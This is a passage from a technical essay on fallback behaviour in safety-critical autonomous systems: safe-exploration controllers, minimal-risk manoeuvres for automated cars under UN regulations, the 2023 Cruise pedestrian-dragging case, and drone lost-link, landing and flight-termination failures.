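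*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of a moving vehicle. Its controller has no fallback policy and starts with little or no knowledge of how its commands affect the motion. It has a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. As long as h does not fall too quickly near the edge, the vehicle stays inside.

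1. Estimate how each possible command would change h, with a margin of error.
2. If some command is acceptable even on the pessimistic estimate, use the one closest to what the ordinary controller wants.
3. When the last such command is about to disappear, switch to exploration. Apply the command with the best optimistic estimate, which is the one that might do most to keep the vehicle inside.
4. Measure the result, update the model and check again.

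The method starts exploring just when a cautious learner would abstain. Capone and colleagues proved that the vehicle stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ if it takes measurements fast enough. The proof assumes that designers know h and that some command always keeps the vehicle inside the set with a margin, but they don't have to know which command it is.

In a cruise-control simulation, the controller explored for about 6 seconds before it could rely on its model, and it kept a safe gap throughout. A simulated quadrotor explored for about 2 seconds and then hovered. Both simulations used 100,000 measurements a second, about a hundred times the rate at which a fast vehicle controller issues commands. Across 100 simulations from different starting points, some runs failed at lower sampling rates, though fewer than with random exploration. Capone and colleagues leave tests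 on a real vehicle to future work.

### Learning the fallback itself

Other researchers train the fallback policy instead of deriving it from a model. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy in simulation, where crashes do no damage and the machine can start from any state. They then train a separate goal policy to reach target positions. At each step, the controller estimates how well the safety policy could still rescue the machine in the worst 10% of cases. If the risk is too high, the safety policy takes over.

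They tested this on two simulated systems in which doing nothing leads to failure, a cart balancing a pole and a model of the Skydio X2 drone. The drone had to stay inside a box 6 m wide and between 1 and 4 m above the ground, without tilting too far. Breaking any of these limits counted as a mistake.

| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
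| Most mistakes in a run | 27 | 7 |
| Fewest mistakes in a run | 0 | 0 |

An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so even the worst cart-and-pole run had a mistake in no more than 2.7% of its episodes. That rate is good for a learner that starts with an untrained goal policy, but it would be unacceptable for cars.

The mistakes also show the danger of overestimating a safe set. In the cart-and-pole runs, every mistake occurred while the safety policy was in control. The controller had detected the danger but switched too late. One pretrained safety policy led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. Before a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates differed widely, which suggests that the safety policy's training had included few similar situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose switching earlier when the estimates disagree.

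*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for a related method called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, the policy prior, trained in a simulator or on old data. During each episode, the controller keeps a running total of penalties for unsafe behavior. Before it takes the learner's action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the penalties from taking that action and then handing over to the prior. If the total would reach the limit, the prior takes over at once.

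Under their assumptions, the method stays within the budget with high probability in every episode, and its regret is sublinear in the number of episodes. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to pass three tyres to reach a goal. Across five repetitions, the car learned to earn roughly twice the reward of its prior policy while satisfying the safety constraint.

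The budget limits expected cost, though. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the constraint allows roughly one crash per hundred episodes. The prior also has to meet the budget under every model that the designers consider plausible, and the car returns to a starting position after each episode. A car on a public road needs to learn without resets and under constraints that keep it out of particular states with high probability, and Wendl and colleagues name both as open problems.

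MASE, an earlier safe-exploration algorithm, assumes that an emergency stop is available when nothing else is safe. Wendl and colleagues call this assumption restrictive because such an action can effectively "stop time" in any state. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out that their cart and drone have no such action.

### When no safe action is left

If the designers' assumptions hold and the vehicle starts in its safe set, it always has a safe action available. But if the car in front brakes harder than expected, or the vehicle hits a patch of ice, it may end up outside the set. No action is then guaranteed to be safe, including the fallback.

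Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, specify what a robot should do when none of its candidate actions passes the safety check. It works through four steps in order until one succeeds:

1. **Stop**, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have certified for that robot.
2. **Recover**, by reversing to the last state in which it had an acceptable action.
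3. **Replan**, with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon.
4. **Escalate**, by asking a person to take control.

The plan assumes that the robot can always stop safely. Engineers verify this beforehand for every state in which the robot is supposed to operate. The safety check applies the safe-set rule with stopping as the fallback, so it rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop safely.

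The later steps offer little extra help to a car on a motorway, because it cannot reverse to where it was a few seconds ago. A fixed-wing drone can neither stop nor reverse. Replanning also takes time. On the robot's own computer, the safety check took 14 milliseconds, while the learned model typically took 590 milliseconds to rank the candidates. A car at 30 m/s would travel 0.4 m during the safety check and almost 18 m during the ranking. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep the learned model out of the part of the system that has to react quickly.

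They tested the design on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes per version.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 54% | 18% | 12% | Not applicable |
| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full check, including ability to stop | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full check and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Full check and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

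Looking more than one step ahead cut collisions from 11% to 4%, although the full check also tested things such as stability and joint limits. In the last two rows, choosing randomly among approved actions led to more than twice as many collisions as using the learned ranking, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the check caught every danger, the quality of the learner would not affect collisions, so some must have come from hazards that the check missed. Zhong and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only modelled hazards, and they mention transparent obstacles and people who move into the robot's path after the check as examples of what it leaves out.

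Once a vehicle has left its safe set, the best it can do is reduce the harm. RSS includes a rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If it can't, braking still lowers the impact speed. In the earlier case where the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car hit it at 42 km/h. If the rear car hadn't braked, the impact speed would have been about 100 km/h.

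### What the learner gives up

A strict filter blocks some useful experience as well as dangerous experience. In the cart-and-pole experiment, the protected learner reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner that was free to fail. The safety policy kept the cart away from targets near the edge of the track. With a stricter threshold for switching, the learner made no mistakes in any run but reached very few targets. On the drone, the protected learner reached almost as many targets as the ordinary one, though its results varied more between runs.

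Joining a motorway lane could be difficult for the same reason. At 30 m/s, a car that must keep 39 m clear in front and behind needs a gap of about 83 m, including its own length. If drivers in the lane leave two seconds between cars, the gaps are 60 m. The car would have to wait for a larger gap, and would never learn whether the drivers behind would have made room.

The lost experience can also keep the safe set smaller than necessary. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s², but its designers cautiously assumed 5 m/s². It then follows other cars at 55 m instead of 39 m. At that distance it seldom has to brake hard, so it gathers little evidence that its brakes are better than assumed.

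Wendl and colleagues reward the learner for visiting situations in which its model is uncertain, as long as the prior policy can still take over within the budget. They also train the learner in a simulation that ends whenever the prior policy would have to take over, which encourages it to find good routes that do not need the prior policy. As the model improves, the prior policy takes over less often. A car could similarly test its brakes on an empty road, where a hard stop endangers nobody, and then safely close the gap by 16 m.

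## Self-driving cars: stopping and pulling over as the fallback

An automated car that cannot continue its trip has to stop somewhere. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition, and it is the closest a car comes to abstaining. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

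The word "minimal" overstates how low the risk must be, because the definition requires only that stopping reduce it. A car that has halted in a live motorway lane can qualify, and so can one that has driven itself back to its depot. Stanford CIS (2022), a centre for law and technology, describes the term as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

Who or what is responsible for stopping the car depends on its level of automation. A Level 3 system drives by itself but can call on a person to take over. It may be able to stop by itself if there is a clear shoulder, but it isn't required to do so everywhere. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. In the standard's example, a driverless car that develops a fault in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for assistance.

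While it performs the fallback, the car may temporarily leave its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed to drive in. Abstaining spares Liaw and Plaut's agent from acting in unfamiliar conditions, but a car may have to drive in such conditions to carry out its fallback. If the driving system is too badly damaged to perform the fallback, a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

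### Stopping can take 17 seconds

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how slow an orderly fallback can be. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing traffic. A driver at the wheel must be available to take over. The fallback sequence for a car at 30 m/s is as follows.

1. The system notices something it cannot handle, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, and asks the driver to take over.
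2. It keeps driving while it waits. The driver gets at least 10 seconds, during which the car covers 300 m.
3. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², so the car needs another 7.5 seconds and about 112 m to stop.
4. The hazard lights stay on, the system switches itself off, and the car does not move again until a person intervenes.

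The abstention bandit is out of danger as soon as it abstains, but this car has to drive competently for another 17.5 seconds and more than 400 m in the same conditions that triggered its request for help. After a severe failure it may skip the 10-second wait, but it still has to bring itself to a stop.

The limit of 4 m/s² helps protect people in the vehicle behind. If a human driver is following at the same speed of 108 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they need a gap of 64 m to avoid hitting an automated car that brakes at 8 m/s². With a two-second gap, which is 60 m, they would hit it at about 24 km/h. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of 14 m is enough. A needless emergency stop is therefore dangerous. UNECE classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which is meant for an imminent collision.

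### Better stopping places demand more of the car

The two simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) are the straight stop and the in-lane stop. More complex fallbacks take the car to the shoulder, off the motorway or to a parking place. The car may also continue for a while at reduced speed, which SAE International calls "limp-home mode".

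| Fallback | What the car needs | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Traffic behind, and anyone in its path if the road bends |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | Traffic behind, and the car's own passengers |
| Stop on the shoulder | Also side and rear sensing, a free shoulder and a gap in every lane it crosses | Traffic in those lanes, and people already on the shoulder |
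| Leave the road | Nearly everything that normal driving needs, and a route | Anyone along the route if the fault gets worse |
| Continue slowly | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | Faster traffic behind |

A straight stop is good enough only on a straight road, because a car that brakes without steering leaves its lane in a bend. An in-lane stop avoids this but leaves the car standing where other drivers do not expect it. The danger depends on where the car stops. Stopping just before a level crossing is a nuisance, but stopping on the rails could be fatal, because a train travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 m to stop.

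Continuing slowly can expose the car to much less traffic than stopping in its lane, though the car keeps relying on a system that may be faulty. Suppose the next exit is 2 km away, other cars travel at 108 km/h and one passes any given point every ten seconds. At 40 km/h the car reaches the exit in three minutes, and about 11 others catch up with it on the way. If it stops in the lane and waits half an hour for help, 180 cars have to avoid it. Stopping is safer if the fault is in the brakes or the forward sensors.

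A car needs the most working equipment to reach the best stopping places, but a fallback often starts because some equipment has failed. Under Regulation 157, a car may change lanes only if it can sense what is in front, beside and behind it, and has no fault that prevents a safe lane change. A car that has lost its rear sensor therefore has to stop in its lane, even beside an empty shoulder. The regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing only systems that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre to drive faster than 60 km/h.

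The regulation also lets a car impose more on other drivers during a minimum risk manoeuvre than in normal traffic. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3 m/s² or leave that driver less than one second's travel behind it. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the braking limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and the minimum gap falls to half a second if the car is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane. In the terms of the abstention bandit, part of the burden of abstaining falls on other road users.

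If the car's sensors detect nothing behind it in a traffic lane, it has to assume that another vehicle is approaching at the edge of their range, at up to 160 km/h. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car would need about 43 m of clear road behind it before moving into a slower lane, if it had signalled early enough for the other driver to brake at once. If it first slowed to 60 km/h, it would need about 113 m. Braking first could therefore leave the car unable to reach the shoulder, even though it seems cautious.

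A car's fallback policy has to choose among several manoeuvres rather than always pulling over, and the regulation requires it to pick the stopping area with the lowest achievable risk "under the given circumstances". That choice relies on the car's assessment of its faults and surroundings, which is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) was an early industry attempt to match the type of stop to road conditions and the state of the vehicle.

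### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 relies on a driver in the car. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a framework for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the new regulation, provisionally number 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. They have six months to respond, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

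The new regulation centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods and keep monitoring their cars on the road, according to UN News (2026).

It also replaces the familiar term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim. According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements set out when a car must reach this condition but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of where to stop range from the car's own lane to the nearest parking space.

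This flexibility makes sense because the best manoeuvre depends on the situation, but it leaves each manufacturer to answer the hard question of which manoeuvre is best in its own safety case. The working group has not settled every detail either. In spring 2026, its experts recommended leaving out one explanation of the fallback because they had not fully explored how it would differ between cars with and without a person to take over (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering body SAE, argues that both kinds of system must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules once they leave their design domain.

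The reporting rules also have a gap. Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft guidance, notes that the regulation does not require a report if the car reaches this condition in an unsafe place, or if it comes into conflict with other road users on the way. The regulation also does not define an unsafe place to stop, and a car that stops on a blind bend could therefore count as a success.

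### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The clearest case of a fallback causing harm involved a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise commissioned an investigation and published the results in a single file, which has two stand-alone parts (Koopman, 2024): a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The account is detailed but not independent, because the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024).

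The published findings give this sequence:

1. A human driver in the next lane, about one car length ahead, hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
2. The Cruise car's sensors detected that impact. The car slowed marginally a fraction of a second before it hit her. Cruise describes this second impact as unavoidable.
3. The car's left wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after contact, and the car first came to a stop 1.78 seconds after contact, according to the Exponent timings quoted in The Autopian (2024).
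4. She was now under the car and out of view of its lidar, the laser sensor that it used to detect objects. The software classified the impact as a side collision instead of a frontal one.
5. The car then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Pulling over is a sensible response to many side collisions, since a damaged car standing in traffic may be hit again. In this case, it made a serious injury worse. It also had little benefit, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, which reported Exponent's findings.

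When the car first stopped, it could have stayed still, an option that vehicles in traffic seldom have. Liaw and Plaut's rule would have kept it there in such an unusual situation. Cruise's software instead treated the stop as the first step of a longer fallback and chose the next step based on a wrong classification.

How sure the car needed to be that no one was underneath depends on the harms of moving and of staying still. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm of dragging that person, and c the harm of standing in the lane. Moving has an expected harm of at least qD, so the car should consider it only if q is below c/D. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay still unless the chance of a person underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A controller that acts on its single best guess about the impact can move when it shouldn't,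 because a side collision may be the most likely explanation even when the chance of a trapped person is far above this limit.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the fault could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce.

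A rule never to move after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave a car with a scraped door standing in a motorway lane. Regulation 157 sets different rules for restarting depending on why the car stopped. Only a person can set the car moving again after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but it may drive off by itself after an emergency manoeuvre once the risk of a collision has gone. The second rule is practical in ordinary traffic, where a car may brake hard for a driver who cuts in and then moves away, but it depends on the car correctly detecting that the danger has passed.

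### Full braking is not always the safe policy

Like pulling over, braking as hard as possible can go wrong, because a full stop prevents some collisions but may cause others, such as a rear-end crash. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rejected it for this reason in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, where they were looking for a "safe" policy against which to judge a driving program. They argued that a good safe policy has to take its surroundings into account.

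They therefore trained one in simulation. It estimates the probability that each possible action will lead to a failure, assuming the car acts at random afterwards. At each step it samples 30 combinations of steering and acceleration and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. This fallback responds to the surrounding traffic but does not guarantee a safe outcome.

The tests used two intersection scenes. In each, a simple driving program shared the road with two other cars. Combining 50 driving styles for those cars with 300 starting arrangements gave 15,000 runs per scene. After every collision, the simulator rewound 2 seconds and searched for settings that would have let the original program avoid the crash. If it found none, it handed control to the learned safe policy.

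| With varied traffic | Oncoming car turns across | Car crosses from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 15,000 runs | 153 | 235 |
| Avoidable with different settings | 75 | 102 |
| Avoidable only with the learned policy | 63 | 53 |
| Neither method avoided it | 15 | 80 |

Across both scenes, the learned policy avoided 116 of the 211 collisions that new settings could not prevent. Many of these crashes were therefore still avoidable two seconds beforehand, though not by the original program.

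Nishiyama and colleagues never compared the learned policy with full braking, so the experiment does not show that the policy is better. The cars moved at no more than 2 m/s, about 7 km/h. At that speed the tested car, which could brake at 1 m/s², needed 2 seconds and 2 m to stop, so full braking might have prevented many of the same collisions. Their case against full braking depends on the argument about rear-end crashes, which is stronger at higher speeds, as the motorway example with a two-second gap suggests.

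One of the simulated crashes resembles the Cruise case in that the car responded correctly at first, then caused harm by moving again when the obstacle was no longer in view. In the simulation, a car ahead stopped suddenly while turning a corner, and the driving program began to brake. It then accelerated again and hit the stopped car, because that car was now outside the area the program was monitoring.

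### How often stopping does harm

A fair measure of a fallback would be injuries per fallback stop, counted separately for each type of road. The available official data don't provide this. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard without good reason or became immobilised. The agency said both problems can increase the risk of a crash, and it also gathered information from five other operators. It closed the case with another Cruise recall.

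More recent slides from NHTSA (2026) sort 272 angle and sideswipe crashes by what the automated car was doing when another vehicle struck it. The categories include "stopped", "parked" and "passenger pick up". In one case, a car had pulled up at the kerb to let out a passenger, who opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. Ordinary stops like this carry some of the same risks as fallback stops. Calculating a crash rate would also require a count of the stops that ended without a crash.

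Even the word "stopped" has needed a clearer definition. In December 2025, AVSC, an industry group that writes best practices for automated vehicles, published a taxonomy of the conditions in which a driverless car can be stationary (AVSC, 2025). Operators could not compare their records reliably if one counted a wait at the kerb as a fallback and another did not.

An operator's overall crash rate gives some indirect evidence about the safety of its fallback, because the total includes any crashes the fallback causes. If a fleet had one serious crash every 10 million miles and made one fallback stop every 10,000 miles, it would make 1,000 stops per serious crash, so at most one stop in 1,000 could have led to a serious crash. A low overall rate is therefore somewhat reassuring about fallbacks, but the bound is loose and applies only to the roads the fleet has driven on.

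The crash rate also leaves out harm other than crashes involving the operator's cars, such as an ambulance arriving late because a robotaxi is blocking the street. Regulation 157 lets an active automated lane keeping system move the car aside to form a corridor for emergency vehicles. But the system switches off at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre, so the car then cannot clear the way until a person moves it. For driverless cars, the draft guidance to the 2026 rules suggests that manufacturers could let police and other road-safety staff drive the car, or arrange for someone to intervene remotely. Remote intervention works only while enough helpers are free.

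### Why city streets are more forgiving

At low urban speeds, most stops are probably close to harmless. The table shows what happens when an alert driver comes upon a stationary car, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Car visible from 30 m | Car visible from 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 18 m | No collision | No collision |
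| 50 km/h | 37 m | Collision at 33 km/h | No collision |
| 108 km/h | 120 m | Collision at 108 km/h | Collision at 56 km/h |

A driver at 30 km/h can stop for a stationary car that becomes visible only 30 m ahead. A collision at that speed involves about a thirteenth of the energy of one at 108 km/h. On a quiet street with good visibility, a stationary car is nearly inert in the sense the abstention guarantee requires, because waiting there seldom makes matters worse.

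On a motorway in fog that limits visibility to 100 m, the same fallback can lead to a 56 km/h collision if traffic keeps to its usual speed. A fleet with a good record on city streets has therefore learned little about what its fallback would do on a motorway, even if the software is identical.

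## Drones: hovering, landing, returning home or ending the flight

A drone in trouble has more options than a car. It can hover, land where it is, fly back to its launch point, or end the flight by cutting its motors or opening a parachute. It usually does one of these because of a lost link, a failure of the radio connection between the drone and its operator. Each option depends on something that may no longer be available in the emergency.

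| Fallback | Common trigger | What it needs | When it is the dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover (multirotor) | Lost link, unclear scene | Position fix, battery, clear air | Battery low, or another aircraft approaching |
| Circle (fixed-wing) | Lost link, unclear scene | Position fix, energy, a clear circle | In a narrow valley or among buildings |
| Land at once | Low battery, failing motor | Clear ground below, or a clear approach for a fixed-wing drone | Over people, traffic or water |
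| Return to launch | Lost link, battery near its reserve | Position fix, energy for the trip, clear air on the way | Strong headwind, or an obstacle on the route |
| Cut the motors | Drone about to leave its permitted area | Empty ground below | Over people |
| Open a parachute | Motor or control failure | Enough height, empty ground downwind | Close to the ground, or upwind of a road |

A multirotor that loses its position fix can still keep itself level, but it drifts with the wind, so hovering no longer keeps it in place. In a 5 m/s wind, it can drift almost 300 m a minute.

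Returning to launch has less obvious risks. In a common version of the routine, the drone first climbs to a preset height to clear trees and buildings, then flies straight back. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge would climb into the deck. If a drone took off from a boat, its launch point may now be open water.

Designers often chain these options. A drone that loses its link might hover for a minute in case the link comes back, then fly home, and land on the way if the battery runs low. This works only if each step leaves enough energy for the next.

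### When home is out of reach

A drone can return home only while

B ≥ d / (a − w) + r

Here B is the flying time left in the battery, d the distance home, a the drone's airspeed, w the headwind on the way back and r a reserve for landing. This is the safe-set rule with battery time in place of braking distance.

Take a multirotor with an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 25-minute battery, 5 minutes of which are reserve. Assume that hovering and cruising use the same power. If it flies straight out, it must turn back at these points:

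| Wind | Latest time to turn back | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 9 km |
| 5 m/s, behind it on the way out | 6 min 40 s | 8 km |
| None on the way out, 10 m/s against it on the way back | 5 min | 4.5 km |

In the second case, a drone whose software ignores the wind turns back after 10 minutes. It is then 12 km out and needs 20 minutes to get home, but it has only 15 minutes of battery left, including the reserve, so it comes down 3 km short.

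Waiting for the link uses the same energy. Suppose the drone has flown 6 km in still air when the link fails. It can hover for 6 minutes 40 seconds and still get home with its reserve intact. If a 5 m/s headwind then picks up, it can hover for only 3 minutes 20 seconds. In that wind, a routine that always waits five minutes would use a third of the reserve before the drone got home.

Past the turn-back point, a multirotor can still land on any small clear patch it can reach. A fixed-wing drone needs a longer strip, a parachute or a net, so its operators have to plan landing sites along the route.

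### Choosing a landing place in 1.3 seconds

When a drone has to land, the nearest flat surface may be a roof with people on it. Large AI models that interpret images can recognize such hazards, but they often take seconds to do so. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that does this slow reasoning before anything goes wrong.

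1. During normal flight, an image model receives a camera picture and a request such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". The system converts the answers into 3D positions and stores them. The query takes 5.8 seconds on average.
2. A reasoning model lists the kinds of failure to expect in the area, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". This takes 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model.
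3. A text-embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, measures how close the description of a place comes to each kind of failure. The system sets its thresholds so that most descriptions from past safe operation pass. Setting them takes another 4 to 5 seconds.
4. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the system rules out hazardous areas and plans a path to a stored landing place. The hazard check takes 0.011 seconds and the planning 1.28 seconds. If no safe path exists, the system tries another place.

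At 15 m/s, a drone covers about 19 m during the last step. If it started the first three steps only after the alarm, it could cover almost 400 m before it began to plan. A healthy multirotor could hover in the meantime, but one with a failing motor could not.

The embedding step can also detect dangerous combinations. A person and a ladder are each harmless to a walking robot, but the system flags a person on a ladder.

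Ganai and colleagues tested the hazard check on written scene descriptions for boats and road vehicles, and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards it caught and the share of safe scenes it passed. The best version on each test scored between 0.90 and 0.97, but the embedding model it used differed from test to test. The model that scored 0.97 on boats scored only 0.73 on the four-legged robot, where it missed 41% of the hazards.

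Even the best embedding model missed 18% of the hazards in the robot test. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that judged each scene directly, caught all of them but rejected 30% of the safe scenes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85, lower than the embedding model's 0.90. A drone with several roofs to choose from loses little by wrongly rejecting one, but landing among people could cause irreparable harm. Errors like o4-mini's would therefore be preferable for such a drone, although the model took about 2.7 seconds per answer.

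In a simulated city, the drone had to land on a roof, and some roofs had people, cars or fire engines on them. FORTRESS produced safe plans more than 90% of the time. One competing method avoided only physical collisions, so it sent the drone towards a rooftop party. Another kept 4 m away from every object it detected, harmless or not, and often found no plan. When FORTRESS found no plan, it was because every roof had a hazard on it. The drone then needs somewhere other than a roof to land before its battery runs out.

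The researchers also flew the system on a real quadrotor and measured the times given above. Motion-capture sensors supplied the drone's position, but a drone over a city would have to estimate its own. FORTRESS keeps a fixed distance from each hazard regardless of wind. It is designed to prevent failures, not to rescue a drone that is already failing.

### What a surveillance drone loses by leaving

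Like the lifeguard's drone that lands, a surveillance drone that turns back when it loses its link also loses sight of the person it was watching. Suppose it is following someone on foot 6 km from base. A replacement flying at 15 m/s takes 6 minutes 40 seconds to arrive, and by then a person walking at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 600 m, an area of more than a square kilometre. The drone could stay and keep recording, but its operator could not see the pictures or step in if something went wrong until the link came back.

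A fixed lost-link routine is also easy to predict, which air traffic controllers want because they have to keep other aircraft out of the way. In 2006 a US border-surveillance drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, controllers had expected it to repeat the course it had flown in several earlier lost-link events, through a corridor north of the town at 15,000 feet and back to its airfield. But its engine had lost power, so it could not complete that course.

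People who want to avoid being watched can learn the routine too. With a radio jammer, they could send the drone home whenever they liked, or wait for it along the route. Changing the routine often would make this harder, but controllers would then always need the latest version.

Landing immediately can be even worse. If the drone lands near the people it was watching, they may capture the aircraft, its recordings and any secret equipment on board. A military operator might therefore prefer a crash to a gentle landing.

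### A Reaper that followed an old route

Keeping a lost-link routine up to date is difficult even when nobody is interfering. On 6 May 2017 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 Reaper worth $10.3 million, although the aircraft followed its stored routine. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* gives this sequence:

1. The crew that had flown the mission by satellite handed the Reaper to a second crew for landing. The aircraft carried an "emergency mission", a list of waypoints to fly if it stopped receiving commands.
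2. The landing crew tried to replace the list with its own. The attempt failed, although the pilot's display briefly showed a message that the transmission was under way.
3. The pilot switched off the satellite modem before landing, a common practice that freed the first crew for other work. This also removed the first crew's link to the aircraft.
4. On final approach, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power. The interference cut off the signal from the aircraft, so the landing crew could no longer see what it was doing.
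5. About a minute later, the crew followed the emergency procedure and shut down its own command signal, which triggered the emergency mission.

The Reaper had been about to land, but it flew away from the airfield along the first crew's waypoints with its downlink transmitters off, and neither crew could get it back. The first crew had not deleted any waypoints before the handover, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly through them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after losing the signal, with no reported injuries.

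The same list might have been a reasonable fallback earlier in the mission, when the aircraft had more fuel. Comparing the remaining fuel with the length of the stored route, as in the battery example, would have shown the problem before the crew triggered it.

### Drones that left their route

The National Academies define a "flyaway" as a case where the link fails or the pilot cannot control the aircraft, and the drone does not behave in a predictable or planned way. A lost link is therefore not a flyaway if the drone still behaves predictably or as planned.

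On 31 January 2017, a US Army Shadow surveillance drone lost contact with its ground station almost immediately after launch in Arizona, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017). Its automatic return routine failed, and the drone flew on for more than five hours, as Flying magazine reported. The Army searched, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to Army Times. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in Colorado, more than 600 miles (about 1,000 km) away.

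Fortune (2017) gave the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles. That is presumably the range of the radio link, so it doesn't limit how far the aircraft can fly without one. In The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), the military analyst Paul Scharre compared the drone with a soldier, who would not keep walking to Colorado after getting lost at the same base.

In an earlier case, the Air Force had to destroy the aircraft. On 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). After the controllers had tried everything to regain control, a fighter pilot fired a Sidewinder missile at it. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* called this the first time a human pilot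 had to shoot down an errant drone. The Reaper hit a mountainside in a remote area, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries.

### Ending the flight on purpose

Some civil drones carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight when triggered. Under guidance from the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, no single failure may take a drone beyond the buffer around its planned flight area if a crash in the adjacent area would be much more dangerous. If one computer both flew the drone and triggered the termination, a single fault could disable both functions, so designers have good reason to keep them separate.

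A multirotor at 100 m that cuts its motors while flying at 15 m/s lands about 70 m further on, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute that sinks at 5 m/s, it lands much more gently, but the descent takes 20 seconds, and a 10 m/s wind carries the drone 200 m. The parachute also needs height, because the drone falls about 20 m first if the parachute takes two seconds to open.

A fixed-wing drone might still glide for a kilometre from the same height after its engine is cut, so its termination system also has to open a parachute or set the control surfaces to make the aircraft spiral down.

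CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), a draft of a common European standard for testing these systems, sets technical requirements and pass criteria. It went to a formal vote in April 2026.
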